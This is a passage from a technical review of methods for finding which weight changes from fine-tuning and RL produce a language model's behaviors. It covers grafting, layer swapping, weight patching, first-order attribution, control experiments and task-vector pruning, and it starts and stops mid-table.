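| Aircraft | 31.1% → 74.3% | 43% | 14% | 68% | 29% |

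In every row, the VO changes alone recover more of the gain than removing them loses, so all five models are closer to the case in which either change is enough. The difference is large for charts and satellite images and much smaller for aircraft. Liao and colleagues had predicted that the VO changes would recover no more than 25% of the gain, but the changes recovered more than that in all five models.

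Much of this redundancy seems to come from using accuracy as the metric. Accuracy counts an answer only as right or wrong, so once one group of changes makes the correct answer score highest, a second group can't improve the result. Liao and colleagues also measured the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus that of its closest rival. Reverting the VO changes in the chart model left accuracy at 98.5% but cut the average margin from 7.6 to 6.1. The margin fell in the other four models too.

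When the VO, MLP and query-key changes are each kept alone, their separate recoveries add up to 130% to 218% of the accuracy gain, depending on the task. For the margin, they add up to 84% to 112%, close to the 100% we would see if the effects were additive. An auditor testing whether a group of weights contributes anything should therefore use a continuous score as well as accuracy.

Keeping a random set of weight changes can also recover 50% of the improvement in loss. Liao and colleagues tested random sets with as many weights in each layer as the VO matrices, or one sixth of the weights eligible for the test. In the chart model, the random sets recovered 55% to 56% of the improvement, compared with 75% for VO. In the aircraft model, they recovered 28%, compared with 50% for VO. VO beat all ten random sets in every model, so the choice of weights matters, but only the amount by which VO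 beat them is evidence for VO in particular.

The MLPs had no such comparison. They contain four times as many weights as the VO matrices, which may explain part of their higher recovery.

### Swapping blocks of layers

When the group under test is a stack of layers, one can cut two models at the same depth and join the lower part of one to the upper part of the other. With a base and a post-trained model this gives four combinations, including the two originals. Let $Y(U, L)$ be the score with early layers from model $U$ and late layers from model $L$. The late layers have two measurable effects:

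$$Y(\text{base},\text{post}) - Y(\text{base},\text{base}) \quad\text{and}\quad Y(\text{post},\text{post}) - Y(\text{post},\text{base}).$$

The first is the gain from grafting the late layers and the second is the loss from reverting them.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* applied this test to five base models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. It swapped roughly the top 40% of the layers between the two models in each pair and looked at the first token on which they disagreed. On average, the instruction-tuned late layers raised their preferred token over the base model's choice by 0.76 logits when they followed base early layers and by 2.44 logits when they followed their own. The second effect was larger in all five pairs, as expected when both the early and late changes are needed. Grafting the late layers onto the base model therefore showed less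 than a third of their average effect in the finished model.

The same work examined the source of this dependence by training pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON. One model in each pair received the format request in ordinary words, and the other received an invented code such as "DAX". The late layers depended more on the new early layers with codes than with words, by 5.6 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, although the total size of the weight changes was nearly the same. A plausible explanation is that the base model's early layers already recognize a request for JSON but have to learn what "DAX" means before the late layers can act on it.

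The two models in a swap need not be a base model and its descendant. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) replaced layers in a DPO-trained version of OLMo 3 7B with layers from a less sycophantic version, one less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Swapping a single layer achieved at most 20% of the reduction in sycophancy, so testing only single layers would have suggested that no part of the network mattered very much. Swapping five adjacent layers achieved up to 76%, while average benchmark scores stayed within 0.6 points of the DPO model's.

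Hybrids can also behave in ways that neither original model does. *Represented but misread* (2026) copied internal signals, not weights, between the base and SFT versions of Apertus, an open language model. The base model scored 0.43 on the paper's measure, and the SFT model scored −0.04. Copying some of the SFT model's signals into the base model at layer 12 lowered the base model's score to −0.48, a shift almost twice the difference between the two models. Weight swaps create the same kind of mismatch, because each part receives inputs that it did not receive in training. A recovery far above 100% or below zero is a warning sign, and reports should include the raw scores so that readers can notice it.

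### First-order attribution as a screen

A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and testing each one exactly requires building and running a separate hybrid. The first-order formula, change times sensitivity, estimates all of these effects at once. Researchers then run exact tests on only the highest-ranked neurons.

The gradient at the base model estimates the effect of grafting a component, and the gradient at the post-trained model estimates the effect of reverting it. Both gradients take little compute. A component that ranks high by one estimate and low by the other probably interacts with other changes or has an effect that is strongly nonlinear in the size of its weight change.

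Most evidence about the accuracy of such estimates comes from attribution patching, which applies the same approximation to internal signals. The results vary a great deal:

- *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and that they were typically about twice too large.
- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two robot-control models. The correlation was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.09, indistinguishable from zero, in π0.5.
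- *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the error in GPT-2 to just four components.

The last finding is encouraging, since a few exact measurements could repair most of the damage if one knew where to make them.

False negatives are the greater danger, because a component that the screen ranks low never gets the exact test. *AtP* (2024) describes one cause. An attention head divides its attention among the earlier positions in the text. When one position already gets nearly all of it, a small change in the head's scores has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change could redirect the head entirely. *AtP* addresses this by recomputing the attention step exactly and using the approximation only for the rest of the network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists cancellation as another known failure, in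 which positive and negative contributions add up to almost nothing.

The same errors can occur when the formula is applied to weights. Researchers can estimate how many important components the screen has missed by also running exact tests on a random sample of low-ranked ones.

### Weight Patching

Sun and colleagues have made the most detailed use of grafting on single components. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B on six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether the model followed each instruction. The tasks were to avoid commas, add a title, divide the answer into sections, put it in quotation marks, highlight parts of it and write entirely in capitals.

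The logit of one token is too narrow a measure of instruction following, because the model has to follow the instruction throughout an answer that may be hundreds of words long. Sun and colleagues used an internal direction instead. They ran the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at one position, which gave a direction $v$ for each layer. They kept the layer where adding $v$ to the base model was most effective at making it follow the instruction. By default that was layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model, 20 of 32 in the middle one and 27 of 40 in the largest.

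Let $F(M, x)$ be the similarity between $v$ and the residual stream of model $M$ at that layer on prompt $x$. The recovery for a component $c$ is

$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c\leftarrow\text{post}},x) - F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{post}},x) - F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right],$$

where $M_{\text{base}}^{\,c\leftarrow\text{post}}$ is the base model with the post-trained weights of $c$ alone, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over prompts. For a neuron, they copied all three of its weight slices. For a head, they copied only the query and output matrices, because heads in the two newer models share key and value matrices. Their head scores therefore omit anything that training changed in the keys and values.

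They also ran activation patching, copying a component's output from the instruction-tuned model into the base model on the same prompt, and measured the effect with the same metric. Activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching mostly identified neurons in the early layers. The two sets of components had limited overlap in all three models.

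The disagreement arises because the output of a middle-layer head in the instruction-tuned model already reflects the changes in the layers below it. Copying that output also transfers the effects of those changes, even if training never altered the head itself, whereas copying the head's weights transfers only what training changed in the head.

To check this account, Sun and colleagues took the top 20 heads from activation patching and used gradients to find the neurons whose weight changes supplied each head. Depending on the model, an average of 34% to 37% of these neurons were also on the list from weight patching. For the best-matching head, the figure was 54% to 57%.

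They then tested groups of top-ranked components on the task of writing in capitals, scoring the models' actual answers:

| Group | Disabled in the instruction-tuned model | Copied into the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Early and middle heads ranked highest by activation patching | Performance fell sharply | Little recovery |
| Early neurons ranked highest by weight patching | Performance fell even more | Much stronger recovery |
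| Neurons after the yardstick layer | Performance collapsed quickly | Large recovery |

The heads are thus necessary but far from sufficient, like component B in the trigger example, which has nothing to respond to without A. Sun and colleagues interpret them as routers that carry a signal from the early neurons to later ones, which turn it into words. The behavior collapsed abruptly once a fairly small set of the early neurons was disabled, although no single neuron accounted for it. Testing neurons one at a time would understate the importance of such a set.

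Weight patching is slow when every neuron is tested. On three consumer graphics cards, exact tests of every neuron took 25 hours for the smallest model, nearly 6 days for the middle one and 20 days for the largest, while exact tests of every head took between 6 and 52 minutes per model. The first-order formula takes only seconds, but in the two larger models it misses about half of the top 1,000 neurons. It is still a useful screen, because 1,000 neurons picked at random from the roughly 553,000 in the largest model would include only about 0.2% of the top 1,000.

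This measure is a proxy for the behavior, and components above the chosen layer cannot affect it. Sun and colleagues therefore scored those components by how close they brought the base model's next-token probabilities to the instruction-tuned model's. In the 8-billion-parameter model, ranking all components this way gave nearly the same results. The choice of tasks is a more serious limit, because they kept only the six IFEval tasks for which they could extract a reliable direction. Behaviors that do not depend on a single strong direction may be organized quite differently.

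### Controls

A result from any of these tests means little without a comparison, most importantly with random groups of weights that match the tested group in number and size of change. Liao and colleagues matched the number of weights in each layer but not the size of change, so their VO matrices might have beaten the random sets partly because their weights had changed more. Researchers can match both by pairing each weight in the group with a random weight from the same layer that changed by about the same amount.

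Random groups can contain something important. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) ran two models on the same prompts and swapped their attention patterns in a band of middle layers. This transferred 61% to 73% of the difference in how cues in the prompt biased the answers. The paper had set a limit in advance on how much random sets of layers could transfer, but two sets in the Tulu model exceeded it, transferring 63% to 74%. Both included layer 17, which turned out to be part of the mechanism. Twenty new random sets for each model, drawn without the suspected layers, all transferred less than 30%. This supports the original claim, but layer 17's role had been identified on the same questions, so a test on new questions would be stronger.

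Scoring several behaviors shows whether an effect is specific to one of them. Reverting a group of weights may weaken a behavior only because it damages the model in general. Sun and colleagues copied the 2,000 early neurons chosen for one instruction into the base model and scored it on all six instructions. The model usually improved most on the instruction they had chosen the neurons for, so the neurons did more than make it better at following instructions in general.

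Finally, one should repeat the training itself with different random seeds. In the experiment with invented codes, the three Qwen runs gave increases of 3.1, 9.5 and 4.1 logits, so any one run would have given an unreliable estimate of the size of the effect. Error bars computed by resampling the test prompts do not include this variation, because the trained model stays the same throughout the resampling.

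## Does the largest change have the largest effect?

The largest weight changes often do not have the largest effect. In one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, half of the layers accounted for nearly half of the squared weight difference, yet swapping those layers between the models hardly affected the behavior that distinguished them. In another experiment, the 10% of weights that changed most accounted for most of a newly trained ability. These results differ partly because of the optimizer and partly because of whether whole layers or single weights were ranked.

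### Layers that changed equally

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models on competitive programming problems. Their 32-billion-parameter runs of a given kind all started from the same SFT model and differed only in how strict the reward was. The loose reward accepted any program that passed the tests with small inputs, which a slow brute-force program can do. The strict reward also required programs to pass tests with large inputs, where slow programs run out of time.

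The two rewards produced models that solved about the same share of problems but failed in different ways. In one setting, models trained on tests of up to 1,000 characters hit a time or memory limit on 17.3% of hard problems, compared with 8.7% for models trained on all tests. The models trained on all tests more often gave a wrong answer or crashed (49.0% against 37.5%).

Zheng and colleagues then subtracted the weights of a loosely trained model from those of a strictly trained one. Each model has 64 layers, so an even split would give each layer 1.56% of the squared difference. Layers 2 to 63 were all close to that share, with layers 24 to 36 slightly above it, while layers 0 and 1 were well below it. The difference was also spread across many directions within each layer, where the ten largest singular values accounted for only 10% to 19% of it.

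To find out which layers mattered, they exchanged blocks of layers between the two models, in both directions:

| Layers exchanged | Share of all layers | Share of the behavioral difference that moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 25% | almost none |
| 48 to 63 | 25% | almost none |
| 24 to 31 | 12.5% | about half |
| 16 to 47 | 50% | all of it, or slightly more |

The outer quarters make good controls because each has twice as many layers as the block from 24 to 31 and nearly twice its squared difference. Per unit of squared difference, that middle block had about four times the average effect. Its layers changed slightly more than average, so someone who ranked the layers by size of change would have looked in roughly the right place, but the difference was too small to predict how unequal the effects would be.

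Whether an effect appeared also depended on the score. Every hybrid solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the hard problems, so the solve rate alone would have suggested that no layer had much effect, but the hybrids differed in how they failed.

The comparison is between two RL models, so subtracting their weights cancels anything both runs learned in the same way. The result therefore concerns the effect of a stricter reward and doesn't show which layers were involved in improving programming in general. The difference also includes random drift, since two runs with the same reward but different random seeds would end at different weights. If that drift is spread evenly across layers and has little effect, it could explain why the differences are so similar in size from layer to layer. Subtracting two runs with the same reward would show how much of the difference is drift.

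### Steering with the whole difference

Although half the layers were nearly inert, the whole weight difference still worked as a control. Zheng and colleagues built models of the form

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{loose}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}} .$$

Values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 blend the two models and reproduced the trade-off seen in separate runs with intermediate rewards. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the strict model. The resulting models wrote programs that hit fewer time and memory limits, but gave more wrong answers, than those of any RL-trained model. Values below 0 had the opposite effect.

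The solve rate stayed nearly flat from $\alpha = -0.5$ to $1.5$. It fell outside that range, mostly because the models reached their token limit without producing a readable answer.

The correct programs also became faster. At $\alpha = 2$, they ran on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's programs on 141 problems that both models solved. On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast.

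The first-order formula explains why this works without any localization. The estimated effect of the difference is a sum over layers, so multiplying the difference by 1.5 multiplies every term by 1.5. Suppose the middle layers lower the rate of time and memory failures by 8 points and the outer layers by 0. After scaling, the middle layers lower it by 12 points and the outer layers still by 0, and the scaling doesn't require knowing which layers have the effect. Successful steering therefore shows that the direction as a whole affects the behavior, but not how the effect is divided among its parts.

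Extrapolation also changes the inert layers. Because the linear estimate fails far from the trained models, these layers may still contribute to the unreadable answers at extreme values of $\alpha$. Extrapolating only layers 16 to 47 would test this. Zheng and colleagues suggest freezing some layers during training, or using LoRA, to obtain a more localized direction.

### The weights that moved furthest in RoBERTa

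Panigrahi and colleagues made the same point about individual weights in 2023. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 13 classification tasks, mostly with SGD. For each task, they searched for a set of weights that would preserve the skill when grafted into the base model, and they limited the set to 0.01% of the parameters, or fewer than 8,500.

With the larger training sets, the grafted models kept more than 95% of the fully fine-tuned model's score on every task. On a sentiment task, accuracy was 92.4% after grafting and 92.3% after full fine-tuning. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 84.7% after grafting and 88.0% after full fine-tuning. Grafting an equally small set of the weights that changed most gave much lower scores.

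The 95% is a ratio of scores, which somewhat overstates the recovery, because QNLI has two possible answers and guessing gives about 50%. The graft recovered 91% of the gain over guessing.

The search procedure shows what the ranking by movement lacked. Panigrahi and colleagues let each entry $m_i$ of the mask vary smoothly between 0 and 1 and adjusted it by gradient descent on the task loss $\mathcal{L}$. The gradient for one entry is

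$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m_i}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{base}} + m\odot\Delta) \;=\; \Delta_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i},$$

which is change times sensitivity, evaluated at the current hybrid. A weight that moved a long way stays out of the set if the loss is insensitive to it, or if its change makes the loss worse. The search recomputes the sensitivities over 100 steps, so it also takes some account of how the selected weights work together.

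The two rankings were related, however, because the search began with the 0.001% of weights that had changed most and made limited additions and deletions. Many of those weights remained in the final set. Choosing weights by size of change therefore gave a poor final set but a useful starting point. The learned set also had the advantage of drawing on labeled examples from the task.

In a further experiment, training only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds after multiplying by its weights, gave 87.8% on QNLI. Copying only the biases from an ordinarily fine-tuned model did not preserve the skill. Biases can therefore hold the skill, but ordinary training does not store it in them alone.

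The most serious limit of this result is that it depends on the optimizer. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW, the search no longer found small sets of weights that performed well until they added a penalty on the total distance that the weights moved. The penalty discourages changes that reduce the loss by less than they add to the penalty. The 0.01% figure therefore describes SGD and penalized AdamW on these tasks. It would be a mistake to expect it in a typical language model, because developers nearly always use Adam or AdamW without such a penalty.

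### Large changes that carried most of the gain

The best evidence in favor of size comes from Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They trained models to judge their own knowledge. The model answers a factual question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows the answer. The main score is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

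where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The hit rate is how often the model claims to know the answer when its answer is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it claims this when its answer is wrong. With a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 35%, $d'$ is about 0.9. A score of 0 means that the claims carry no information.

Park and colleagues trained the model with an evolution strategy, which needs no gradients. It makes 32 copies of the model, adds random noise to each, scores them, and shifts the weights toward the noise in the better copies. They repeated this 750 times, then ranked every weight by how far it had moved and added the changes back to the original model, largest first.

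| Model | $d'$ before and after training | $d'$ with the largest 10% of changes | Recovery of $d'$ | Recovery of raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.75 | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.86 | 78% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 0.89 | 83% | 46% |

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the model's claim matched the correctness of its answer. In the smallest model, the scores rose quickly up to the largest 5% of changes and more slowly after that.

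Adding the largest changes first could hide the value of the small ones, because the score may already be close to its ceiling when the small ones are added. Park and colleagues checked this in the smallest model by adding the smallest changes first. The smallest 60% of the changes had almost no effect by themselves, and most of the improvement came with the largest 30%. The order in which changes were added therefore does not explain why the small ones seemed unimportant.

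Here the size of the change was a good guide to which individual weights mattered, but it did not single out any part of the network, because the weights that changed most were spread fairly evenly across layers and component types. There were also many of them. A tenth of the smallest model is about 150 million weights, compared with a few thousand in the RoBERTa grafts.

Park and colleagues suggest that there may be a specialized subnetwork for self-knowledge. The training method offers a plainer explanation for part of the pattern. An evolution strategy leaves a great deal of noise in the weights. With a learning rate of 0.0005, noise alone would move a typical weight by about

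$$0.0005 \times \sqrt{750/32} \approx 0.0024,$$

whether or not the weight matters. Suppose the changes follow a bell curve of roughly that width. The largest 10% then hold 44% of the squared change, and the smallest 60% hold only 13%.

The useful effect should be divided in about the same way. A large change has a larger effect than a small one and is also slightly more likely to point in the rewarded direction, so its expected contribution grows with the square of its size. In the two larger models, recovery of raw agreement was 46% and 52%, close to the 44% expected from this calculation if there is no special subnetwork. Recovery of $d'$ was clearly higher, but a score that levels off as it improves exaggerates the value of the first changes. Repeating the training with different random noise would be a better test, because if there is a real subnetwork, many of the same weights should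 change most again.

### Undoing the largest relative changes

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with AdamW on short factual questions, such as which country a place is in, and then reset the most-changed weights to their base values.

Ye and colleagues ranked individual weights by relative change, not by the distance each moved. If one weight moves from 0.00002 to 0.00012 and another from 0.0200 to 0.0201, both have moved by 0.0001. Their relative changes are 500% and 0.5%, so the first goes back to its base value long before the second. Since AdamW moves most weights by similar amounts, the weights ranked first are mainly those that were close to zero.

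They trained separate models on facts that the base model recalled with different success. The table gives accuracy on new questions about the same topics, after training on 1,920 examples:

| Weights restored | Never recalled | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 52.4% | 58.8% | 57.7% | 55.2% |
| 10% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 58.2% |
| 20% | 54.8% | 58.3% | 62.2% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
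| 40% | 55.4% | 22.1% | 60.0% | 6.9% | 56.5% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Undoing the largest relative changes made all five models more accurate at first. It often improved their recall of the training facts too, so these changes had effects beyond overfitting. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, restoring 10% of a fine-tuned model's weights to their base values raised its accuracy from 57.7% to 59.6%, but restoring 40% lowered it to 0%.

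Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the parameter updates in SFT do not improve the model's knowledge. This percentage is a share of the total relative change, not of the number of weights. Relative change is a weight's change divided by its original value, so it can be very large for weights that start near zero. After training on 1,920 examples, the 20% of weights with the largest relative changes accounted for about 92% of the total. If every weight had moved the same distance, those weights would account for only 20% of the squared change. The experiment shows that the model can do without the changes to about 20% of its weights, and sometimes 40%. This is a much weaker claim than saying it can do without 90% of its training.

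In the first column, going from 40% to 60% restores only another 2.4% of the summed relative change, but accuracy drops from 55.4% to 1.5%. The hybrid has probably lost the ability to answer in the question format that fine-tuning taught, rather than the facts themselves, since the base model can recall many of them when it completes an ordinary sentence. Changes that looked negligible on this measure were helping the model answer in that format, at least once the others were gone. Restoring the weights in the opposite order, as Park and colleagues did, would show whether these small changes are enough on their own, and removing changes at random would provide a baseline.

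Ye and colleagues also restored four layers at a time. Judging by the scores, they probably used the models trained on 240 examples, which had accuracies of 54% to 59% before restoration. Restoring layers 0 to 3 reduced accuracy to between 3% and 22% in four of the five models. Restoring any block between layers 4 and 27 changed it by less than 3 points. Yet the weights they classified as redundant were spread almost evenly across the 32 layers, each of which contained 2.8% to 3.8% of them. About 81% were in the MLPs, which hold the same share of all the weights in a layer.

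This is nearly the reverse of the result for the programming models, where the first 16 layers had almost no effect. The two experiments measured different things. The programming models already shared a format and differed in the kind of program they wrote, while Llama-3-8B had to learn a prompt with new tags around the question. Early layers may have to detect these tags before later layers can respond to them, as in the experiment with invented codes for output formats.

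### Giving every layer the same relative change

Another approach is to control the size of the changes during training. Billa (2026) did this in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, which studies how much a network's internal signals change at different depths. Billa ran the same 290 inputs through each model before and after fine-tuning and compared the signals at seven depths using Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of signals to match the other as closely as possible. Billa then fitted a line to distance against depth. A positive slope means that the signals changed more at depths closer to the output.

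The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, across 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The standard recipe used lower learning rates for earlier layers, which made larger updates more likely in later layers, and this difference might fully explain the slope. To test this, Billa repeated some of the runs but rescaled each layer's update after every optimizer step to 0.1% of the layer's weight norm, keeping its direction. If unequal update sizes were the only cause, the slope should disappear.

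The outcome depended on the architecture and on the task. In models whose MLP reads the attention output, as in the equations at the start of the report, 10 of 12 slopes stayed positive. In the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the slope for next-token prediction rose from 0.51 to 0.61. Other models run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, and only 2 of their 8 slopes stayed clearly positive. In one of these models, Pythia-160M, the slope for next-token prediction fell from 0.13 to zero. Pythia-1.4B, a larger model of the same design, still had a slope of 0.27 with equalized updates, so the difference between architectures does not hold consistently in larger models.

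The positive slopes fell most consistently with SimCSE, which trains a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence. Its slope fell to zero or below in all four models that predict text from left to right. Billa attributes this to the early layers, which receive almost no gradient on this task, so rescaling their tiny updates to the standard length mostly amplifies noise.

These results show that updates of equal relative size can have unequal effects on the internal signals, but not which layers produce a behavior. The residual stream carries each layer's contribution to later layers, so the signals near the output could change most even if every layer contributed equally. The control also equalizes the size of each update but not the total change, so a layer whose updates keep the same direction will end up further from its starting weights than one whose updates cancel.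 Billa mentions an alternative that would equalize the effect of each layer's update on the model's output, but it would require much more computation.

### When size is a usable guide

The effect of the optimizer is easiest to see in a single step. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the training loss for weight $i$. SGD and Adam's first step then give:

| | Change in the weight | First-order effect on the loss |
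|---|---|---|
| SGD | $-\eta\,g_i$ | $-\eta\,g_i^2$ |
| Adam | $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ | $-\eta\,\lvert g_i\rvert$ |

Under SGD, the weights that move furthest also have the largest effect. Adam's equal steps hide that order.

Under SGD, the match between the size of a weight's change and its effect weakens over a long run because the gradients change. The match also holds only for the training loss. An unintended behavior has its own gradients, so a weight that moved far because doing so reduced the loss may be irrelevant to that behavior.

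The table sets the experiments side by side:

| Study | Unit ranked | Training | Behavior or signal scored | How well size worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Layers | RL | Slow versus wrong programs | Poorly: sizes nearly equal, effects very unequal |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Weights | SFT with SGD | Text classification | As a starting point only |
| Park and colleagues | Weights | Evolution strategy | Judging own knowledge | Well |
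| Ye and colleagues | Weights, by relative change | SFT with AdamW | Factual questions | Poorly: undoing the largest changes helped |
| Billa | Layers, with size held equal | AdamW, several objectives | Internal signals | Explains part of the pattern in some models |

The rows differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to any one factor. The cleanest comparison is within the RoBERTa experiments, where switching from SGD to AdamW removed the small grafts while the model and tasks stayed the same. The layer-level results for the programming models and Llama-3-8B gave no reason to expect the layers that changed most to be the ones that mattered.

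The size of a weight change is most useful for comparing weights with similar sensitivities, such as those within one matrix after training with SGD. For a model trained with Adam, multiplying each change by the gradient of the behavior in question works better, takes seconds and requires only a set of prompts. If the behavior isn't yet known, there are no such prompts, and size may be the only ranking available. It is still worth testing whether that ranking predicts effects in the model before relying on it, which takes only three hybrids: one with the largest changes grafted in, one with the smallest, and one with an equally large random selection.

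## What pruning task vectors shows about small changes

Engineers have compared large, small and random weight changes many times, mostly to save storage. A service that offers a hundred fine-tuned versions of one base model can keep the base once and store each version as a task vector, but a full task vector is as big as the model. Pruning sets most of its entries to zero, which returns those weights to their base values. These experiments show that many changes that are each too small to matter can together produce much of a behavior. How well pruning works depends on how far training moved the weights.

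### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues subtracted task vectors from CLIP models to make them forget individual tasks. In the largest of the three models, subtracting a task's vector lowered accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, averaged over eight tasks. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random vectors that matched the task vectors' size in each layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left average accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9%.

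They also built vectors by analogy. To classify Yelp reviews without labeled Yelp data, they took the vector from training on labeled Amazon reviews, added the vector from training on plain Yelp text and subtracted the one from training on plain Amazon text. With a small version of T5, this gave 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for training on labeled Amazon reviews alone and 91.1% for training on labeled Yelp reviews.

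Adding the vectors of two tasks, A and B, changes the score on task A by approximately

$$\sum_i \Delta^A_i\, g_i + \sum_i \Delta^B_i\, g_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is the sensitivity of task A's score to weight $i$. The second sum is interference. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, names the assumption behind addition as near-orthogonality, meaning that the vectors of different tasks lie almost at right angles. That is a rough guide at best, since two vectors can be at right angles while B's changes still fall on weights to which task A is sensitive. Pruning reduces the number of places where the two can collide, which is the second reason people do it.

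### One thousand changes

Suppose post-training changed 1,000 weights that feed one output, each acting on an input of 1. If 990 of them rose by 0.001 and ten rose by 0.02, the output would rise by 0.99 + 0.20 = 1.19. The ten large changes would make up 80% of the sum of squared changes but only 17% of the rise in the output.

| What is kept | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 changes | 1.19 |
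| The largest 100 | 0.29 |
| The largest 100, multiplied by 10 | 2.9 |
| A random tenth | 0.12 on average |
| A random tenth, multiplied by 10 | 1.19 on average |

Keeping only the largest 100 changes keeps all ten of the 0.02 changes but only 90 of the small ones, so most of the effect is lost. Multiplying the kept changes by ten overshoots because they are larger than average. A random tenth of the changes is a fair sample, so multiplying it by ten gives the right answer on average.

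How far a single random draw may miss follows from a short calculation. Let $c_i = \Delta w_i x_i$ be the contribution of weight $i$. Drop each change independently with probability $p$ and divide the survivors by $1-p$. With $b_i = 1$ for a survivor and 0 otherwise, the pruned effect is

$$\hat C = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{1-p}\, c_i .$$

The average of $b_i$ is $1-p$, so the average of $\hat C$ is the original total. The variance of $b_i$ is $p(1-p)$, and dividing $b_i$ by $1-p$ divides its variance by $(1-p)^2$, leaving $p/(1-p)$. Independent variances add, so

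$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat C) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2 .$$

At a 90% drop rate, the first factor is 9. The squared contributions sum to 0.00499, so the variance is 0.045 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. Most of the variance comes from the ten large changes, each of which is either dropped or multiplied by ten.

With 100,000 changes in the same mix, the total would be 119 and the standard deviation 2.1, so the typical relative error would fall from 18% to under 2%. The relative error falls because all the changes push the output the same way. If half of them pushed it up and half down, the total could be near zero while the standard deviation stayed the same.

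### Random dropping against keeping the largest

The random rule, introduced in 2023, is called DARE, for "drop and rescale". Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Language Models are Super Mario* on models fine-tuned for instructions, mathematics and programming, and could usually drop 90% of the changes with little loss. A 70-billion-parameter mathematics model still worked after losing 99% of them, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed, as one would expect if the error averages out over more weights.

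The rescaling is essential. After 90% of the changes were removed, the internal vectors of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model kept a cosine similarity to the originals above 0.95 with rescaling, but only about 0.68 without it (1 means the same direction).

Yu and colleagues also compared DARE with keeping the largest changes. DARE's random dropping did better in most cases, most clearly at high drop rates. When they added DARE's rescaling to the size-based rule at a 70% drop rate, the GSM8K score fell from 46.70 to 0.37, and scores for following instructions and programming collapsed too. The example shows a milder form of the same overshoot.

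The comparison puts size-based pruning at a slight disadvantage, because dividing by $1-p$ is the right correction for a random sample of changes but not for the largest ones. Before rescaling, keeping the largest 30% of the changes gave a score of 46.70, compared with roughly 55 for the unpruned model. In the 1,000-change example, the largest 100 would need a factor of about 4, and a size-based rule with its own tuned factor might have done better.

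Yu and colleagues also deleted 10% of the fine-tuned model's weights, instead of returning them to their base values. A 13-billion-parameter mathematics model's score on GSM8K fell from 64.22 to 0.38. They conclude that fine-tuning unlocks abilities the base model already had rather than introducing new ones. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because deleting a tenth of the weights at random probably damages the model's command of language so badly that it would fail at arithmetic whether that ability came from the base model or from fine-tuning.

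### Where random dropping breaks down

WizardCoder-Python-13B is a programming model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained much further on code. Yu and colleagues computed the difference between WizardCoder's weights and Llama 2's. When they dropped only 10% of the entries in this difference, the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 63.41 to zero. These entries were often above 0.01, whereas the entries in WizardCoder's difference from Code Llama were usually within 0.0002.

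The variance formula accounts for this. At the same drop rate, changes 50 times larger produce 50 times the noise. Dropping 10% of the changes produces a ninth of the noise of dropping 90%, so dropping 10% of the large changes still adds more than five times as much noise as dropping 90% of the small ones. That noise is added to everything the base weights compute. The finished model was the same in both cases, so how redundant its changes look depends on which earlier model one subtracts from it.

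Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, derived a bound on the error that grows with the same two quantities, the drop rate and the squared contributions. They then compared pruning rules on a mathematics model whose weights had moved by 0.017 on average. The unpruned model scored 64.5 on GSM8K:

| Share dropped | Random, rescaled | Keep the largest | Keep the largest after weighting by input |
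|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
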